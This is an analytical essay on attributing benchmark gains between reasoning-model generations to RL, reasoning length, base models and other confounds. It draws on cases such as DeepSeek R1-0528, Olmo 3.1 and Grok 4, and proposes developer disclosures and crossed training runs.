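They don't show that RL produced the gain alone. R1 used an average of 12,000 tokens per AIME question and R1-0528 used 23,000, and the model card itself attributes the AIME gain to deeper thinking. A rough calculation shows how much the extra length could matter. On OpenAI's chart for o1, each tenfold increase in inference compute added about 30 points on AIME. At that rate, going from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens adds

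30 × log₁₀(23 / 12) ≈ 8.5 points

which is about half of the 17.5. For length to explain the whole gain, each tenfold increase would have to add about 62 points. But the rate of 30 comes from another model, on another year's AIME, so the even split is only an illustration.

A single RL run shows how closely training and length can be linked. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model first trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt. The model had to compress its reasoning, so its scores fell at first and took 1,000 to 2,000 RL steps to recover. Its developers then raised the limit to 16,000. Within 500 steps, the average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%, after which both levelled off. They saw a similar pattern when they raised the limit to 24,000 and 32,000.

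More RL steps and longer answers contributed jointly to those seven points. Extra steps at the old limit might have added little, since the model had only just recovered its earlier performance. A longer limit without further training might also have added little, because the model had learned to finish within 8,000 tokens. If something similar happened between R1 and R1-0528, the two causes interact, and the even split above is only one of several ways to divide the gain between them.

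The test conditions may also have changed. The model card lists a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer for all of DeepSeek's models. But several of its scores for the old R1, including 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and 79.8% on AIME 2024, are identical to those DeepSeek published in January, when the limit was 32,768. DeepSeek probably copied them rather than rerunning the tests. R1's answers on AIME averaged 12,000 tokens, so the lower limit would have cut off only the longest ones and can't explain much of the gain.

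Chance can't explain the AIME gain either. DeepSeek averaged 16 answers to each question, and with 30 questions the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is less than 3 points.

The weights of both R1 and R1-0528 are public, so anyone with enough hardware could stop R1-0528 at various output lengths and compare the two models at equal token counts. This would measure the gain at equal length, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the additional RL compute from that of the new algorithms or any new training tasks.

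The model card also compares two models built on the same base. DeepSeek took Qwen3 8B Base, a small open model from Alibaba, and trained it on reasoning written by R1-0528. The resulting model scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.0% for the version Alibaba post-trained itself. It also led on AIME 2025, by 76.3% to 67.3%, but was slightly behind on GPQA Diamond, at 61.1% to 62.0%. Different post-training can therefore change a small model's maths score by about 10 points while leaving its science score almost the same. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the new model learned by imitating a larger one that had already been trained with RL.

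### From Olmo 3 Think to Olmo 3.1 Think

The step from Olmo 3 Think to Olmo 3.1 Think, at 32 billion parameters, is the closest to an RL-only change between two released reasoning models. The Allen Institute produced the newer model by extending the older one's RL run by 21 days. According to its announcement, the extension used the same RL dataset for additional epochs, or full passes through the data. The two models therefore share the same base model, mid-training, fine-tuning, preference tuning and pool of RL tasks.

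| Test | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 | +20.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.5 | 78.1 | +5.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 89.0 | 93.8 | +4.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 76.0 | 80.1 | +4.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 76.8 | 80.6 | +3.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.5 | 83.3 | −0.2 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 58.1 | 57.5 | −0.6 |
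| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) | 74.2 | 69.1 | −5.1 |

The launch announcement also mentions stronger coding, but the three coding tests in the institute's tables changed by only −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 points.

The first RL run took about five days. If it used the same number of chips as the extension, total RL time rose from 5 days to 26, or a little over fivefold. The gain on AIME 2025 then works out at

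5.6 / log₁₀(26 / 5) ≈ 8 points per tenfold increase

which is about half of the 16.5 points that Ord read off OpenAI's chart for o1. On IFBench the same calculation gives about 29 points, and on the coding tests roughly zero. The effect of more RL on a fixed base thus depends heavily on the test, even within one run.

The fivefold figure is approximate. The team lost at least one of the first five days to technical problems, which would make the increase slightly larger. Days on a cluster are also a poor measure of computation. Better software let the team repeat its 15-day RL run for the 7-billion-parameter model in 6 days, with similar results.

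The large IFBench gain partly reflects training on similar tasks. Ettinger and colleagues used about 105,000 prompts for RL, of which about 30,000 included up to five constraints on the response, such as a required format. They drew the constraints from IFEval and the training portion of IFBench. Another 15,000 prompts came from the training portion of OMEGA, a maths benchmark on which the score rose by 2.6 points. But training on similar tasks doesn't guarantee a gain. The data also included about 23,000 coding prompts, and the coding scores stayed flat.

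The main thing this comparison doesn't control is reasoning length. The model's attempts during RL averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could run to 32,000, so it had room to learn to write longer ones. Some of the AIME gain may therefore come from longer reasoning, as it did with R1-0528. The institute's score tables don't give answer lengths, but the Olmo weights are public, so a tester could check this by running both models and counting their tokens.

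The choice of starting point could also slightly affect the comparison, because the team extended its best RL run, and the best of several runs often scores a little high by luck. If that happened here, the score for Olmo 3 Think is slightly too high, which makes the measured gain slightly too small.

Scores from the intermediate checkpoints help separate the gain from RL from the gain from preference tuning. According to a table reproduced on FriendliAI's *olmo 32b noxet* page, the model scored 66.2% on AIME 2025 after fine-tuning, 70.7% after preference tuning, 72.5% after the first RL run and 78.1% after the extension. RL therefore accounts for 7.4 of the 11.9 points gained after fine-tuning, and preference tuning for the other 4.5. Attributing all 11.9 points to RL would overstate its contribution by about 60%. Preference tuning also took far less computation than RL. The team could test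 a full set of learning rates in about 18 hours, using 64 chips for each.

The Technical University of Darmstadt has repeated the experiment on the smaller Olmo 3 7B Think. According to the *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* page on Hugging Face, the new model received about one more epoch of RL with the same data and settings, which raised the total from 1,500 steps to 3,350. The university tested both models with the same software.

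| Type of test | Olmo 3 7B Think | With one more epoch of RL | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 71.1 | 70.5 | −0.5 |
| Reasoning | 75.8 | 76.7 | +0.9 |
| Coding | 76.6 | 75.0 | −1.6 |
| Safety | 70.7 | 74.5 | +3.8 |
| Instruction following | 64.9 | 71.5 | +6.6 |
| Open-ended chat | 52.1 | 41.6 | −10.5 |

Instruction following improved and open-ended chat got worse at both sizes, so these are probably real effects of more RL on this mixture of tasks. Only the larger model improved at maths, possibly because it got more than five times its original RL, compared with just over twice for the smaller one. A smaller network may also have less to gain. Or the larger model's gain on AIME 2025 may be partly due to chance, since 5.6 points is less than two problems on that test.

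The Darmstadt team built this model as a control for OlmoLogic, which was trained for the same number of RL steps but also on logic puzzles. The two are one of very few public pairs that separate the effect of the choice of RL tasks (d in the first section's formula) from the effect of the number of RL steps.

Among the 2026 open releases, Instella-MoE's checkpoints allow the same kind of stage-by-stage comparison as Olmo's. However, they cover only one model and don't include a successor. DeepSeek documented the step from V3.2 to V4 in detail, but it replaced the base model and the post-training at the same time.

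### Experiments that start from one base

Researchers can hold more fixed when they train the models themselves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores change as RL compute increases. They mostly started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, changed one part of the training recipe at a time, and fitted each run with the curve

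R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems solved, C is RL compute and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose, using invented values, that a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, that C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, and that B is 1. The model reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, about 56% after 100,000, and just under 60% after a million. The first tenfold increase adds 16 points and the second adds only 3. An RL gain measured between two early generations could therefore be much larger than the gain from the next tenfold increase.

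Most changes to the recipe affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but some moved the ceiling. For example, computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling with the same base model and tasks. Two developers could therefore use equal RL compute on the same base model and get different results because of a setting that neither would think to mention in an announcement.

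Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then used the early part of a 100,000-GPU-hour run to predict its result, and the prediction was accurate. They measured performance mainly on held-out problems of the same type as the training problems, so the prediction is a better guide to practised skills than to new ones.

They found that allowing language models longer attempts during RL slowed progress at first but raised the performance ceiling, so the return on RL compute depends on reasoning length. A larger base model also had a much higher ceiling, and passed the smaller model's final performance with about a sixth of the RL compute. Shen and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between base model and RL in chess.

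#### RL and fine-tuning on the same data

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching the same base model to reason. They trained one copy with RL and fine-tuned another on the same dataset, and did this for both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows some of the scores.

| Test | Qwen3-4B: base | Fine-tuned | RL | Qwen2.5-7B: base | Fine-tuned | RL |
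|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |

Fine-tuning and RL differed most clearly in their effects outside mathematics. Fine-tuning cut the larger model's CommonsenseQA score from 77.6 to 30.1, while RL barely changed it. So if a new generation improves in maths without losing other skills, RL is a more likely cause than fine-tuning on worked solutions alone.

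The differences in maths are less certain. On MATH-500, RL beat fine-tuning by 8.6 points on the smaller model, but its 2.2-point lead on the larger one could be due to chance. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/30, so they probably come from single runs of the 30 problems, and a lead of two to four problems is weak evidence that one method is better.

Even with identical data, only fine-tuning trains the model on complete worked solutions, so its result depends on who wrote them and how well they suit the model. Ettinger and colleagues found that training their fine-tuned Olmo model on more reasoning from Qwen3 32B made it worse. But the same kind of reasoning helped when they paired it with much weaker answers from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo to prefer the better answer in each pair.

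Shi and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 26.0% on MATH-500 before RL and 77.0% after. The experiment described next started from the same base model but measured it at 71.1% before RL and 84.4% after. The apparent gain from RL is therefore 51 points in one study and 13 in the other, mostly because the untrained model's scores were so different. Differences in prompts and grading are the most likely reasons. Wu and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5's base models scored worse on MATH-500 in a chat format.

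#### Replacing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where in a model's answers RL helps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on maths problems and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers to each. RL raised the score from 10.00% to 19.32%.

They then let the two models write answers together. At each position, both models looked at the text so far and picked the token they considered most likely. If they picked the same one, the base model wrote the next token as usual. If they disagreed, the team used the RL model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions, and the mixed answers scored 18.44%. The share of the RL gain recovered is

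(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) ≈ 90.5%

with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered 107% of the gain for this model, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

The method needs the trained RL model at every step to decide which tokens to replace, so it does not follow that RL contributed only 4% of the improvement, or that a developer could get 90% of it without RL. Simple substitutes failed. When the team made the base model write "Wait" at points where the RL model often does, accuracy fell to 4.5%. When they started with the RL model's usual opening word and then used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy was 14.7%. About three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, so no short list of special words would reproduce the effect.

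Reasoning length changed here too. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the RL model's 6,504. The mixed answers averaged 6,217, so a few changed words were enough to make the base model write almost twice as much. All the models had the same limit of 8,192 tokens, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better choices from the effect of longer answers.

The gain attributed to RL also depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the RL model scored almost twice as high as its base. With 256 attempts, the gain was close to zero: both models solved about 61% of the problems at least once, while the mixture solved 67.5%. On these problems, RL mainly made correct answers more frequent and did little to expand the set of problems the model could solve.

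#### The opening words

One token can account for part of the gain from RL. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin every answer with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, its AIME score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the RL gain.

On easier problems the effect can be much larger. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model start every answer with the same two tokens: a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". This raised its MATH-500 score from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RL. RL itself had raised the probability of this opening, from 0.14 to 0.65 in one of the team's runs.

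Longer answers don't fully explain the result. The opening increased the average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but it also improved scores when the team cut all answers off at the same length, for cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more. Some other openings produced answers twice as long but scored worse than no fixed opening.

The team traced the effect to mid-training, where "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. They replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the mid-training data and retrained the model. When they made this model begin its answers with "Chicken", it scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. Mid-training had linked a word to careful reasoning, and RL then made the model use that word more often. The gain depends on both stages, like the interaction in world C.

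If the new generation continues from a model that already begins its answers well, as Olmo 3.1 did, this easy gain isn't available again. If the developer starts from a new base instead, RL has to teach the habit again. Comparing each base with its finished model then counts the gain in both generations, even though it adds nothing to the improvement from one generation to the next.

#### From small models to the largest

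Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and problems with a single short answer. Developers of the largest models also use RL on tasks that take hours and involve many tools, so the exact figures, such as the 90.5%, probably don't apply to those models. The effect of more RL on maths differed even between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo.

The problems these comparisons reveal are more likely to carry over to the largest models. RL lengthened answers in models from several families, and R1-0528 showed the same combination at 671 billion parameters. The effects of RL also depended on the base model in chess networks, the ScaleRL experiments and the edited Olmo data. A claim that these problems disappear in the largest models would need evidence from those models.

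R1-0528 scored 17.5 points higher than R1 on AIME 2025 from the same base, even though R1 was already a large reasoning model with well-established format and opening words. This gain also counters one objection to relying on small experiments, which is that RL on a small base might mostly correct those habits, and a large model that already has them might gain little from more post-training.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

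For closed models, outsiders have only the developer's account of what stayed the same. xAI gave an unusually specific one when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Its chart showed equal pretraining compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4, but about ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for the reasoning version of Grok 3. xAI said it had used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL at the scale of pretraining.

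If the two models share a base, this comparison is a larger version of the Olmo extension, with a known ratio of RL compute. But the chart is also consistent with a new pretraining run on better data, or with more mid-training of the old network.

The announcement also shows that xAI changed more than the amount of RL. xAI said that it had expanded its training tasks from mainly maths and coding to many more fields, and that better infrastructure and algorithms had made training six times more compute-efficient. It also used RL to teach Grok 4 to use tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, Grok 4 scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them, while a version that ran several agents in parallel reached 44%. The measured gain over Grok 3 therefore depends on which score an analyst uses, a choice unrelated to pretraining.

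The efficiency claim makes the tenfold figure harder to interpret. If the efficiency gain applies to RL and xAI counted raw compute, the training could have had the effect of a sixtyfold increase under the old methods. If xAI instead included the gain in its count, actual operations would have increased less than twofold. A curve fitted to "ten times the RL compute" would have a very different slope in each case.

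If xAI used the same base for both Grok models, as it claims, then post-training, tools and reasoning length produced the whole gain between them. The claim is unverified, but it is useful because it narrows the possible explanations, and xAI would risk embarrassment if a former employee contradicted it. Outsiders can test the corresponding claim about R1-0528 by comparing public weights, but they would need both sets of Grok weights to do the same. Even proof of a shared base would not show how much of the gain came from RL.

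## Disclosures that would make attribution possible

xAI narrowed the possible explanations for Grok 4's gains with a statement about equal pretraining compute. Developers could rule out or measure most of the other confounds by making six disclosures with each new model. None of the six requires publishing weights, and developers already hold most of the information.

| Disclosure | Confound it removes | What it leaves open |
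|---|---|---|
| Lineage: the pretraining run, any mid-training, and the checkpoint at which RL began | The base model, if both generations began RL from the same checkpoint | How much a new base added, if they didn't |
| Compute for pretraining and for RL, with the counting rule | Uncertainty about the amount of RL | How many points that compute produced |
| Scores of the base and of intermediate checkpoints | Gains from earlier stages that look like gains from RL | What the same RL would do on another base |
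| Reasoning tokens per problem at each effort setting, with scores | Reasoning length | How much compute each token takes |
| The old model's score in the new scaffold | Tools and scaffold | Whether the scaffold suits one model better |
| RL tasks by category, and their overlap with the tests | Unknown practice on test-like tasks | How many points the practice added |

A lineage statement has to name the checkpoint where RL began, because two models can share a pretraining run and still differ in mid-training. It should also cover any training text written by earlier reasoning models.

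A compute figure means little unless the developer states what it counts, as the case of DeepSeek-V4's specialist models showed. The rule suggested earlier leaves out experiments but includes the compute used to train models that supplied data. It would work well if developers also listed the compute for each stage separately.

Base model scores are useful but easy to misread. Suppose the old base scores 10 before RL and the new one 20, while the finished models score 40 and 70. RL added 30 points to the old base and 50 to the new one. The extra 20 could come from better RL or from the same RL working better on a stronger base, so we can't conclude that the base contributed 10 points of the 30-point gain between generations and better RL the other 20. Scores from checkpoints within each RL run avoid this problem because they show what more RL did on that particular base.

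A developer should publish the average and spread of reasoning token counts, and the number of parallel chains. It could also state how much compute a token takes compared with the previous model. A ratio such as 2.5 would let outsiders convert token counts into relative compute without learning the size of either model.

Rerunning the old model in the new scaffold requires no training. For example, running GPT-5.6 Sol through the Provider Adapter on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games would supply the score missing from the comparison with GPT-6 Astra.

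A developer can describe its RL tasks in general terms, for example by reporting that 40% of attempts were software tasks and 30% were maths. It might also report whether any tasks came from a benchmark's own training set and what a search for leaked questions found. Outsiders could then compare gains on the kinds of task that were used in RL with gains on the kinds that weren't.

### Which disclosures answer which question

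To learn how additional RL affects a fixed base model, an analyst needs the scores and RL compute of several checkpoints from one run, plus confirmation that the tasks didn't change during the run. A developer could get all of this from its records.

Measuring the gain at equal reasoning length requires no information about training. Scores and token counts for both generations at several effort settings, in the same scaffold, are enough. Outsiders can collect much of this data while the developer still offers the old model, though they can't see how many reasoning chains a product runs in parallel.

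Determining how much of the total gain came from one cause is harder. The six disclosures are enough only if they show that a single thing changed. If the base and the RL both changed, as they did between Sol and Astra, separating their effects requires crossed training runs, with the old RL recipe applied to the new base and the new recipe applied to the old base. For a closed model, only the developer can do these runs, because only it has both bases and both recipes.

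### Two extra training runs

The table shows an invented case with two released models and two crossed ones. Each model takes the same test twice, once with a limit of 5,000 reasoning tokens per problem and once with a limit of 20,000. The old model normally uses 5,000 tokens and the new one 20,000, so the gain reported at launch would be from 40 to 70.

| Base | RL recipe | New training needed? | Score at 5,000 tokens | Score at 20,000 tokens |
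|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | No | 40 | 44 |
| New | Old | Yes | 46 | 52 |
| Old | New | Yes | 45 | 56 |
| New | New | No | 55 | 70 |

Starting from the old model, longer reasoning adds 4 points. At 20,000 tokens, the new base alone then adds 8, the new RL alone adds 12, and the combination adds another 6:

4 + 8 + 12 + 6 = 30

If the analyst instead changes the length last, longer reasoning earns 15 points, because the new model makes better use of it. Averaging over all possible orders gives about 10 points to the base, 11 to RL and 9 to longer reasoning. If all eight scores were public, readers would no longer have to guess them, though they could still disagree about how best to divide the credit.

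Two crossed runs make many combinations testable because reasoning length, tools and scaffold can change without new training. If each of these has an old and a new version, the four models can produce 32 of the 64 combinations in the first section. Separating the amount of RL from the choice of RL tasks requires the other 32, which would take four more training runs.

The developer would not have to repeat any pretraining, since both base models already exist. Suppose the new generation took 100 units of compute for pretraining and 20 for RL, and the old RL recipe took 2. The two crossed runs, with the new recipe on the old base and the old recipe on the new base, would then take about 22 units, or 18% of the new model's training compute. Stopping each run a tenth of the way through would reduce that to about 2%. The ScaleRL experiments suggest that early results can predict the rest of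 a run, although a prediction that works for one recipe may fail for another.

The developer also has to define "the old recipe on the new base". If the new base uses three times as many parameters per token, the same number of attempts takes about three times the compute, so the developer has to choose whether to hold attempts or compute fixed. The old recipe may also work badly on the new base because the developer tuned its settings for another network, and the crossed model's score would then understate what the new base can do. A short search for suitable settings would reduce this problem if the developer reports the search and puts the same effort into it for both crossed models.

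### What developers publish now

The system cards that accompany new models contain very little of the information needed for attribution. OpenAI describes Astra's data and training in two general paragraphs with no figures. Elsewhere in the card, it says that its alignment improvements ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading used in RL. Pretraining and RL therefore both changed, but the card's account of training doesn't describe either change. The description of data is also shorter than the one for GPT-5.6, which at least named broad sources: public internet data, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers.

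GPT-6.2 Astra's card may be no more informative. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the card's sections on safety, safeguards and monitoring and lists none on training, although Mowshowitz skips parts that look as expected.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but its section on training takes up about half a page, much of it about the company's web crawler. Anthropic makes one precise statement about lineage, that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. The section on training doesn't mention whether they share a base with Fable 5. According to the card, Anthropic saves snapshots during training but normally reports scores only for the final one, so it could test the intermediate snapshots too.

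Google's Gemini 3 model card also contained only a very brief description of training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

#### Public summaries under the EU's AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the content used to train each new general-purpose model. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, but the form also has a field for "model dependencies". OpenAI's entries in this field are its clearest public statements about lineage. It describes three models as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

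OpenAI adds that each summary covers all later releases in the same "model lifecycle". In EU guidance, a lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", according to the European Commission as quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Further development by the same company, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model under these rules, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). If OpenAI uses the term in this sense, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Astra each had its own large pretraining run. That would contradict the SemiAnalysis claim that the whole GPT-5 series used GPT-4o's base, and it is better evidence than a knowledge cut-off or a price.

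A completed training-content summary still doesn't prove that a model has a new base. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a field for the model that a new one was built on, but the field covers only models already on the EU market. OpenAI never sold the pretrained network underneath GPT-4o, so it could arguably have built GPT-5.2 on that network and still filled in the form correctly. Similarly, in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the field for Claude Opus 5 reads "Not applicable", which leaves open whether Opus 5 and an earlier Claude model share an unreleased base. Adding "or of any unreleased checkpoint" to the question would close this gap.

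The summaries also confirm that OpenAI trains new models on text from older ones. GPT-5.2's synthetic data came partly from GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family, and Astra's came partly from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6. Some of what earlier models learned through RL has therefore probably passed into later ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much synthetic data it used or at which stage of training, so outsiders can't estimate the effect.

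Data sizes are reported in bands too broad to help much. All three OpenAI models fall into the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", but a developer could go from 11 trillion tokens to 110 trillion without leaving that band. The only visible change is in video, where GPT-5.2 is in the middle band and GPT-5.5 is in the top one, over a million hours. The form also combines all stages of training, so it doesn't separate pretraining data from RL data.

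Many summaries are vague or missing. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, which mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Google had used one document for a whole family of models, even where the models and their training differed significantly. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Sol. AIAL raises the possibility that Luna is Sol's base model. Sol might instead belong to GPT-5.5's lifecycle, in which case GPT-5.5's summary would cover it, or OpenAI may not have published the document. OpenAI could resolve this with a one-sentence statement of Sol's lineage.

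#### Documents for regulators and customers

EU regulators can see more than the public. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers must keep technical documentation for companies that build products on their models, and must give documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The EU's voluntary code of practice provides a Model Documentation Form that covers the design of the training process, the data and the training compute. The AI Act lists compute among the information for authorities, but not among the information for companies that build on the model. It also requires recipients to protect trade secrets. EU customers of OpenAI can request the documentation through a form, according to the company's *EU AI Act* help page.

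Developers also have to notify the Commission when a model reaches, or is likely to reach, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. PPC Land reports that they have two weeks to do so and must explain how they calculated the figure. The guidelines include an annex on what to count, with one method based on hardware and another on the model's architecture. Developers could use this existing common rule to publish their total compute. But the required figure covers compute as a whole, and a regulator couldn't tell from it alone whether a new model had more pretraining or more RL.

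#### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic survey of company practice, found that disclosure had become worse. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including nine on compute, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports in an accompanying overview, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that OpenAI and Google scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture.

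The 17-point fall is itself confounded, because the team also changed the indicators and made several stricter. Other evidence suggests that disclosure did decline. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. But IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may value such information more than consumers do, and it is under less pressure than OpenAI or Anthropic to protect a lead at the frontier.

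### Objections from developers

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If a rival learned that most of a 30-point gain came from RL on scientific computing, it would know where to spend its own money. The Commission accepted a version of this argument when it designed the public summary. According to its explanatory notice, the template uses broad ranges and omits the exact data mix partly to protect trade secrets.

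Developers could protect some secrets by publishing ratios. A statement that RL compute rose eightfold doesn't reveal the cost of the run or the size of the model. But developers would need to specify how they counted compute, or the figure would be as ambiguous as the tenfold increases that OpenAI and xAI announced for o3 and Grok 4. Ratios also wouldn't hide the most valuable fact, how many points each kind of spending produced. Delaying publication would protect that better. Developers replace their models every few months, so a crossed run published a year later would describe a recipe they had probably stopped using. DeepSeek published R1's training hours about eight months after releasing the model.

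The risk of copying is a weaker objection to these six disclosures. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI strengthened its protection against distillation in GPT-6.2, but nobody can distil a model from a table of token counts and benchmark scores. Concern about copying justifies hiding the reasoning text but not its length or the name of the base model.

Some disclosures require far more resources than others. A lineage statement takes almost no effort, while crossed runs occupy chips that the developer could use for its next model. Sharing checkpoints also raises security concerns. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them because of the model's hacking abilities, so it would be unreasonable to expect the company to give copies to outside researchers. It could still test the checkpoints itself and publish the scores.

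Selective reporting is the hardest problem. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer can report its RL compute when the figure helps promote a release and omit it the next time. It could also run both crossed models on twenty benchmarks and publish only the three that support its preferred account. Agreeing on the counting rule and the list of tests beforehand, and using them for every release, would make this harder. Outsiders would still have to trust the numbers unless someone independent checked them.

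Disclosure would also benefit the public, because governments already receive advice that depends on attribution. Bengio and colleagues tell policymakers that improvements increasingly come from "post-training" techniques, in which they include using more computing power at answer time. Separate figures for RL and reasoning length would show whether a gain came mainly from computing power used once in training or from using more of it on every answer.

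### What outside evaluators could check

Confidential access would let an independent group verify the figures without publishing them all. Anthropic already gives external testers versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, according to its card. Comparing such versions can isolate the effect of one part of post-training, although Anthropic provides them for assessing risks, not for explaining benchmark gains.

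Two recent arrangements go further by giving outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

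Both arrangements are for safety assessment, and neither company has promised to explain what caused its models' gains. METR's broad access at Anthropic could probably extend to training records. At OpenAI, access to such records would depend on the scope agreed with each group, and the company would probably redact exact figures for RL compute.

Evaluators have a safety reason to ask for these disclosures. Anthropic assesses whether its models are speeding up its own AI research, partly by tracking how fast their capabilities improve. A sudden jump could mean that AI was accelerating the research, or that the company had trained a much larger base model. To tell the difference, an evaluator would need to know which base model each generation was built on and how much compute each training stage used.

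Even a redacted report could help the public. METR might confirm that two models began RL from different checkpoints and that RL compute rose by a factor of between 3 and 10, without disclosing either total. It could also check that a developer had run the crossed models it described and had reported every test on the agreed list. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that information shared privately can't replace public transparency. Public attribution largely depends on whether evaluators may publish such conclusions, because outsiders would otherwise have only the same two scores as before.
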